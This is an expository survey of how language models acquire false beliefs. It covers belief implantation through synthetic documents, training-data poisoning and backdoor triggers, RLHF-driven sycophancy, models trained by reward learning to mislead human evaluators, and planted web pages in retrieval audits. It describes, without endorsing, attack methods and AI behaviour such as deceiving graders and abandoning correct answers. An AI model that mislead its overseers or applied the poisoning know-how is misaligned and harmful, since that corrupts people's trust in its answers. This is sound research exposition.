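| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before the data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
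| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

They compared this training with persuasively stating the falsehood in the model's prompt and with directly editing the model's parameters.

The first tests measured generality, meaning whether a model uses a false claim in tasks that don't mention it. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Models trained on the documents generally answered as if the false temperature were right, as did models that had the claim in their prompt, but directly edited models mostly did not.

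The second set tested robustness. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models with the claim only in their prompt often gave it up. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious falsehoods. They sometimes argued for it with details from the documents.

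Longer reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. They varied the length of the reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens (words or word fragments) and found almost no relation between its length and the model's belief in the claims. Beyond that length, the model only repeated itself. It switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Most switches were towards the truth on the egregious claims but towards the falsehood on the more plausible ones. In one of their examples, the model recalls that 350°F is common advice but still settles on 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens.

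One reason for this may be that the model can only check the claim against its other beliefs, and the documents had supplied many that supported it. Slocum and colleagues suggest another reason, that current training gives models little incentive to criticise beliefs they hold firmly. If so, different training could improve the result.

### Internal signs of an implanted belief

A model might act on a claim while still representing it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. They trained ordinary probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims outside the egregious group, the probes classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. They did the same for claims given in the prompt, which models abandoned when challenged,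 so a probe classifying a claim as true is weak evidence that the model firmly believes it.

A stricter test used a model with 20 false and 20 true implanted claims. The researchers trained probes on labelled implanted claims and tested each probe on a claim it had not seen. The probes detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods, but they still missed the false events dated after the end of the model's data and three of the five dated before it. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the synthetic documents overused words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up traces of that. The test also required someone to label implanted claims as true or false in advance, and the user of a deceived model may not have a trusted source for those labels.

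What models seemed to believe after training on the egregious falsehoods varied with the question. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. No single level of confidence fits both responses, so by the working definition of belief this model did not clearly believe either that law or the correct one.

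A claim's plausibility to the original model, measured by the probability that model assigned to the false answer, accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The false belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, but egregious claims needed more. Training on many kinds of document made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in distant contexts. With the same amount of training, belief in one egregious claim was 80% when the researchers used 40,000 different documents but 50% when they repeated 2,000.

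Across several model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, training implanted false claims at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones. But the experiments concentrated a lot of text about one claim at the end of training, which is not how a falsehood on the web usually reaches a model. The scores also depend on another language model's judgement of each answer, and they exclude ambiguous answers. For events after its training data ended, the original model often favoured the false version even before the added training, because the real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising.

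### False facts supplied in the prompt

Models tend to use a falsehood in their prompt without believing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to believe such falsehoods. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact stated in a marked field of the prompt before each document. They then put a new false fact in the field and questioned the model about it.

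The belief rate is the share of responses in which the model acts on the false fact without mentioning, even in its written reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training set, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned to treat whatever appeared in the field as established knowledge. Like the models in the earlier study, it invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated.

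Some of this increase reflects a change in how the model's responses present the fact. In a smaller test with 80 new facts, the original model acted on the false fact in 30% of responses, but in only 8% without citing the prompt. Training on 500 documents for each of 40 facts raised these figures to 57% and 32%. A model that stops citing the prompt may hold the fact more firmly, or may only have learned to omit its source.

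Harder tests suggest that the belief was shallower than one implanted by documents about a single fact. The model gave up the belief more often when a user challenged it twice, and egregious falsehoods were again among the hardest to implant. Unlike in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, events after the training data ended were also hard to implant, because the model knew nothing about them and tended to attribute them to the prompt.

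Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates the model's intermediate activations into words. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared prominently. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for a false fact in the special field as for a true one. This is evidence that training changed more than the model's wording, although the researchers warn against relying on behaviour alone. They also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the belief rate on some tests. However, they note that this could teach the model to hide its source without changing what it believes.

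The new facts in these tests came mainly from the same program as the training facts, and the models had at most 27 billion parameters. The models were deliberately trained to trust one part of the prompt, so the results don't show how a model treats false pages it finds through a live search.

### Learning which sources to trust

Learning that some sources are less reliable than others could protect a model from false text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can produce this ability. They gave invented aliases to famous people and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Some sentences defined an alias, for example stating that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Separate question-and-answer pairs gave facts about the person behind an alias, such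 as that xyz was a queen.

Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as source names. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs, and definitions from the second never did. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without question-and-answer pairs, and then asked it questions about the new aliases. The model answered more accurately when the definition had come from the first source.

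The model had learned the words of both kinds of definition equally well, since its training loss was essentially the same for each. But it used definitions from the first source more when answering other questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as learning how to learn. The first stage had changed the model so that the same kind of training step now affected its answers more when the text came from the first source.

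The researchers call the effect small but significant. It became noticeable at about one billion parameters, grew with model size, and was stronger when a source's name was a better guide to its reliability. It also depended on word order. Some results do not fit a simple account of trust. When the researchers asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions from an entirely new source than on those from the source that had always been reliable. They could not explain this result, which reversed when they trained the model on both stages together.

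Slocum and colleagues found much less sensitivity to sources. Their documents implanted claims equally well whether they cited real institutions, invented ones or none. In another test, each document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and designed to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The original model readily recognised such a document as unreliable when asked about it, but training on the text still implanted the claim.

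The two findings may be compatible. In the experiment with aliases, other text in the training data repeatedly confirmed or contradicted what a named source stated, which provided evidence of that source's reliability. The training run contained no comparable evidence about the notice at the top of a synthetic document, and nothing else in the run would have led the model to store the claim differently. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the claim was true, the belief did not carry over to ordinary conversations. In that training, the instruction to pretend could account for the model's false answers.

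Learned trust of this kind is also limited because the model can compare a source only with the rest of its training data, not with the facts. In the experiment with aliases, a "reliable" definition was one that agreed with the question-and-answer pairs. If most of the pairs had been false in a consistent way, the same process would have favoured the source that shared their errors. Learned source weighting can therefore help when a minority of sources are misleading and the rest of the data contradicts them, but it can make matters worse when most sources are misleading.

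### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can mislead a model by planting false or harmful text in a minority of its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. They found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make the attack harder on larger models because they train on more text.

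The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the attack aimed to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Under the older assumption that an attacker must control 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

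Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean data. The task probably matters too. A rare trigger phrase has no established meaning, so little in the clean text contradicts what the poisoned documents teach, whereas a false claim about history or medicine is contradicted by every true passage on the subject. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to make a model believe something false, with the training concentrated on one claim, so the figure of 250 documents should not be applied to false beliefs.

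The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage in two other experiments. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, during the later training that turns a model into an assistant, models learned to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been distributed during training, so it is unclear how much of such an effect would survive the full training of a commercial model.

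Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test questions do not contain the trigger. For the same reason, bounds that limit only the average error of a model trained on corrupted data offer little reassurance. If the trigger appears in one input out of a million, a model that fails on every such input has an average error only 0.0001 percentage points higher than a clean model's.

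False medical facts can be similarly hard to notice. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's parameters could insert incorrect biomedical facts without harming its performance on other biomedical tasks. The study tested this with 1,025 false facts. A good score on a general medical examination is therefore poor evidence that a particular statement about a drug is correct. The study changed the parameters directly, so it does not estimate how much false medical text in training would have the same effect.

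## Feedback from graders who can be fooled

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. In much of this training, a grader gives each of the model's answers a score, or reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that compares the answer with a key, or another model. This training favours true answers only if the grader scores them higher than false ones.

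### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high predicted scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome. If the original model gives answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*), and its reward is *r*(*y*), the trained model gives it a probability proportional to

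*p*(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where a larger β means more weight on reward and less on staying close to the original model.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it in 20% of its answers. Raters like agreement, so an agreeing answer earns one point more than a correction. With β at 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, so the model agrees 65% of the time. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time before training, that would rise to about 0.7%. A model is therefore largely protected if it is already sure of a fact regardless of what the user believes.

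Training can increase agreement even when corrections earn more on average. Suppose corrections earn 1 point, while 95% of agreeing answers earn nothing and 5% are charming enough to earn 5 points. Agreement then earns only 0.25 points on average. At β = 0.5, training lowers the rate of agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%, but at β = 1 it raises the rate to 43.5%. This happens because training weights each answer by the exponential of β times its reward, which heavily favors the few charming answers.

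### Scattered and systematic grading errors

Graders' mistakes, like false statements in training text, do more harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. It accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, regardless of the answers' other features. Correct answers then earn 1 − *b* on average and wrong ones earn *a*, a difference of 1 − *a* − *b*. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that such errors multiply the training signal by this amount. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, the signal falls to 0.7 of its full strength, and training still pushes the model towards correct answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments consistent with the prediction that such errors mainly affect how fast a model learns.

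The same paper describes a dispute about training models with incorrect rewards. A 2025 study found that Qwen models could learn mathematics from such rewards, but a 2026 rebuttal argued that noise in the rewards does hurt performance. If a reward carries no information about correctness, any improvement must come from abilities the model already had or from the training procedure, so the 2025 finding would not show that models can learn new truths from a bad grader.

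Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers but 95% of wrong answers written in a particular confident style. Training will favour that style over the truth. Such answers may be so rare at first that the grader's overall error rate looks acceptable, but they become common because they score well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites false positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for graders misled by phrases such as "Let's solve it step by step". It also cites graders that rejected up to 38% of correct answers, for instance by failing to recognise that 12/36 equals 1/3. Some developers avoid outside graders by rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, but this also rewards any mistake that most of those answers share.

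### Reporting the facts or predicting the grader

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what a model learns when people label its training data. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out actions that lead to a video they are likely to approve of. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering.

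To ask about the diamond, the developers add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. The reporter could become a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the diamond's position into an answer in human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

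If people label 1,000 training questions correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator both match every label. If people get ten labels wrong, the human simulator still matches all 1,000, but the direct translator matches only 990. Training therefore favours the human simulator where people are fooled, and favours neither reporter where they are not. Careful labelling removes the penalty for accurate reporting, but the training data still don't determine which method the system learns, just as the pictures of stars and moons don't determine whether it learns shape or position. The difference would appear only later, when a more capable system found actions that could fool people.

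This is a worst-case argument about an imagined system, and it doesn't estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters in different ways and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails on new cases probably fails by imitating people, so an alarming answer that people would not have given deserves attention even if most reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if developers have trained any of the reporters to raise alarms or to differ from the others.

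### Models that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training by reward teaches a model to persuade its graders of falsehoods. They gave models with about 7 billion parameters two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

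For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments on this task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programs, they gave a reward if the code passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

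The researchers then hired 35 people to evaluate the answers and 10 programming students to evaluate the code. For 250 problems, each group judged output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
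|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably responsible.

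Before training, a model might start by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Programs written after training were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even when they were wrong. Training removed the contradictions and obvious bugs that people had used to detect errors, but the errors remained.

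The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes, so evaluators with more time might have done better. The experiment shows that the effect can arise under a standard procedure, but the models are small and old by current standards, and the size of the effect may be quite different in a current commercial model. The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Their probe did little better than guessing, although a similar method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

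### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than be accurate. Many researchers blame it on human raters who prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that optimising such rewards changed models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. More recent work suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

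*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open model families through training. Each model first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and was then trained on preferences. The researchers measured how often models abandoned correct answers under challenge, agreed with a user's opinions, and flattered users who asked for advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average in those four. In all nine, the fine-tuned model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points in agreement with users' opinions, came from a final stage of training with automatically checked rewards.

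These results don't rule out human raters as a partial cause of sycophancy. Other models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had gone through preference training themselves. In all three families, the answers that the preference data marked as better also scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate, so part of what raters reward is agreement with users who are right.

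The findings also conflict because "sycophancy" covers different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They separated a model's lead, which is the log-odds of its own answer over a rival answer, from the push, which is how much a user's claim reduces that lead. Suppose one model splits its probability 95 to 5 between a right and a wrong answer, and another splits it 70 to 30. The same push of 2 towards the wrong answer lowers the probability of the right answer to 72% in the first model and 24% in the second, so only the second changes its answer.

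Models trained only to predict text already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. However, when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the text-prediction models mostly kept their correct answers, while most of the released versions abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had low confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. If the user instead named a wrong answer, fully trained models from three of the five families switched to it on nearly all questions, however confident they had been in their own answers. Switching regardless of prior confidence looks more like compliance than like learning from evidence.

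Human preferences are again not clearly the cause. In one model family, giving in was most common after supervised fine-tuning and became less common with preference training, while in another it increased at every training stage. Yang and colleagues also disagree with Yao and colleagues about the original models, which in their tests abandoned correct answers more often than the fine-tuned versions did. Yang's team used escalating rebuttals and freely written answers, while Yao's team used a single short reply and lettered options. Both studies mainly covered models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

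### Grading that rewards guessing

A grader who is never fooled can still teach a model to state falsehoods if the scoring rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models have this flaw. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Guessing therefore can't lower a score, and it raises the expected score whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

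Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the remaining 30 correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to those 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets 6 of them right and scores 76. The second ranks higher on the leaderboard, although it gave 24 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and his co-authors propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. A model that answers with confidence *c* has an expected score of

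*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Under this rule, the guessing model above would score 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, while the cautious one would keep its 70 points.

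Kalai and colleagues propose the rule but leave open whether existing models would adjust their answers to a stated threshold. They want it in the main benchmarks rather than separate tests for false statements, because developers compete on the main ones. The rule also depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. A model that has learned a popular myth and gives it 90% confidence will still answer at *t* = 0.75. It loses three points if the answer key is right and gains one if the key repeats the myth.

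### Confidence after training by reward

The best predictor of text matches the frequencies in that text, but a model rewarded only for correct answers does best by always giving the most likely one. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being correct and answer B has a 40% chance. A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, whereas one that always picks A is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability the model gives A towards 100%, even though the evidence for A has not changed.

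The available measurements partly fit this account. A comparison that OpenAI published in 2023, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Yao and colleagues, who measured how firmly models hold their answers, found that training after the text-prediction phase multiplied the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by about 2 to 20. The released models gave their chosen answers a median probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. The study did not test calibration directly, but a model whose typical confidence is far above its accuracy is likely to be overconfident.

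Other observations fit less well. In the two model families with a public version from every training stage, leads had already grown during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. In one of them, Tülu 3, a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers left the lead unchanged. Training on human preferences may also make a model more accurate and less well calibrated at the same time, since Kalai and his co-authors cite evidence that it reduces models' tendency to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both sets of measurements cover only the probabilities that models assign to lettered options. The confidence a model expresses in words, which is what most users see, may change differently.

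## Misleading inputs and feedback loops after deployment

A system can give false answers after deployment even if its training sample was representative, its labels were correct, and nothing fooled its graders. Other people choose many of its inputs, and its own answers can change the cases it receives next.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The simplest model that can fail in this way is a linear one, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the inputs are the brightness of 1,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". An attacker who knows the weights brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each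 of the others by 0.01. Every change adds 0.001 to the score, so together they add

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0.

A picture of a dog that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5 and is classified as a cat, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the pixel scale.

Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel out. Ordinary test images contain random noise but no noise chosen to match the weights, so testing on them doesn't reveal the weakness. The gap widens as images get larger. With 100,000 pixels and weights of the same size, the attacker can move the score by 100, while random noise moves it by about 0.3.

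Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this linear explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Earlier, researchers had attributed adversarial examples to neural networks being highly non-linear. But the linear explanation doesn't fit deep networks well. It assumes that a network behaves linearly in the area around an image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two images lie in different linear regions, and that the network is more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above proves that tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't explain why a deep network responds to the particular changes that fool it.

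One explanation of adversarial examples is that they are defects in the model, blind spots left over from training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead attribute them to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can erase or forge. In one experiment, they altered each image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary images well, so the invisible alterations must have carried information that also holds for ordinary images.

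Grote and colleagues call this the predominant interpretation and cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner among its supporters. If this interpretation is right, an adversarial example differs from a failed shortcut, because a non-robust feature can stay reliable in every ordinary setting and fail only when someone deliberately fakes it, while a shortcut stops working when the system moves to a new setting.

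The interpretation has critics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, reasoning that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that only some attacks exploit non-robust features. Others, which it calls adversarial bugs, exploit flaws in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

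If adversarial examples come from a pure defect, a developer could remove it without losing anything. But if non-robust features are real evidence, a network that ignores them is harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, much as a predictor that ignores a shortcut does worse wherever the shortcut still works. As of 2026, no known defence eliminates adversarial examples, and Grote and colleagues describe work on robustness in general as largely trial and error.

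### How a planted page enters an answer

An attacker can fool a chatbot that searches the web, without knowing its weights, by publishing a page that ranks highly for the right question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system turns a user's question into a search query, a search engine ranks the matching pages, and software copies text from the top few into the model's prompt. The model then answers based on that text. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, distinguishes this attack from poisoning a model's training data because it works immediately and doesn't change the model. He also describes a lawful industry, generative engine optimisation, in which more than 50 companies help clients get their material into AI answers.

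Clean pages on other subjects offer no protection, because the system reads only the pages that match the question. *i can make your llm believe what i want*, a blog post by dadaam, describes a study in which attackers added five malicious texts to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones and achieved a 97% success rate. They could add texts directly, whereas attackers on the open web would first have to get their pages ranked highly.

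Planted pages face the least competition on topics that few other people have written about, which researchers call data voids. Suppose a search returns ten pages and the ranking favours neither side. If 180 honest pages and 20 planted ones discuss a claim, about one of the ten results will be planted, but all ten will be if only the planted pages discuss it. Invented events often create data voids because reporters rarely write about things that didn't happen. The planted pages may also seem to confirm one another, although ten sites that copy one statement provide little more evidence than the statement itself.

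### Audits of chatbots and the Pravda network

The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 of these sites in dozens of languages in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). By one estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have very few readers, and one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network's real targets were search engines and AI models.

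NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. It put each claim to them as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it, and 18% did neither. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article that spread a false claim.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, in four separate runs from each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

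The two teams asked different questions and counted misinformation differently. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. The academic team asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the answers cited Pravda (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*). NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while the academic team counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard's 34% therefore overstates the risk for someone who asks a neutral question. The academic questions weren't easy, though, since five came from NewsGuard and another five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Some of the difference may come from the choice of chatbots,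 or from fact-checks that appeared between the two tests.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids rather than a successful campaign to manipulate the models. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the prompts modelled on obscure stories. If citations had been spread evenly across prompts, about eight would have come from the three prompts on broad, widely debunked claims. This counts against the idea that volume alone is enough, because the network publishes on broad topics too. But nearly all the citations came from repeated runs of one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot, so they are weaker evidence than 34 independent cases would be. The two explanations are also compatible, since a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. The researchers doubt that Pravda does so, because it republishes material regardless of what other media have covered.

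Tests in other languages fit the data void explanation. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* describes how Copilot answered a question about a false report that a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in Ukraine. Copilot rejected the report in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. NewsGuard's European head suggests that models are better at rejecting false claims in widely spoken languages, especially English.

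Audits from 2026 still disagree about how often chatbots repeat propaganda. Pplware reports that when NewsGuard tested five Pravda claims in January, chatbots repeated them as true half of the time. In July the British think tank Demos published a test of 50 lurid claims from a fake human rights organisation under EU and US sanctions, such as that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected the claims in some way. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model never part of the public ChatGPT, and flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* criticised the questions as leading. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that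 chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) is the most direct test of data voids. It used topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers (about 20% of all its answers on contested claims), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

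| Audit | Choice of questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt | 34% repeated the claim, some with a caveat |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 3 broad claims and 10 specific ones | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 lurid claims from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% endorsed or legitimised the claim |
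| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, 20% to 34% as true |

These percentages measure how often chatbots fail on questions that auditors chose for their difficulty. Estimating how often ordinary users receive propaganda would require data on what those users ask.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral gave four different answers in eight attempts, ranging from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. In one answer, Claude reported the claim but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. That is about the best a system can do in a data void, where it can often trace a claim to its source but not verify it from the pages it retrieves.

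Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough to keep a model from repeating their false claims. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect. NewsGuard had warned of this, since Pravda copies its material from other sources that would remain available.

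### Predictions that change what they predict

Some systems change the outcomes they predict because people act on their predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. This influence can make the prediction come true or prevent it from coming true.

In their framework, θ stands for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that results once people use that model. A model θ* is performatively stable if

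average loss of θ* on *D*(θ*) ≤ average loss of θ on *D*(θ*), for every θ.

Retraining the model on data produced by its own use would return the same model. Its predictions then match the outcomes that occur when people act on those predictions, which may differ from what would have happened otherwise.

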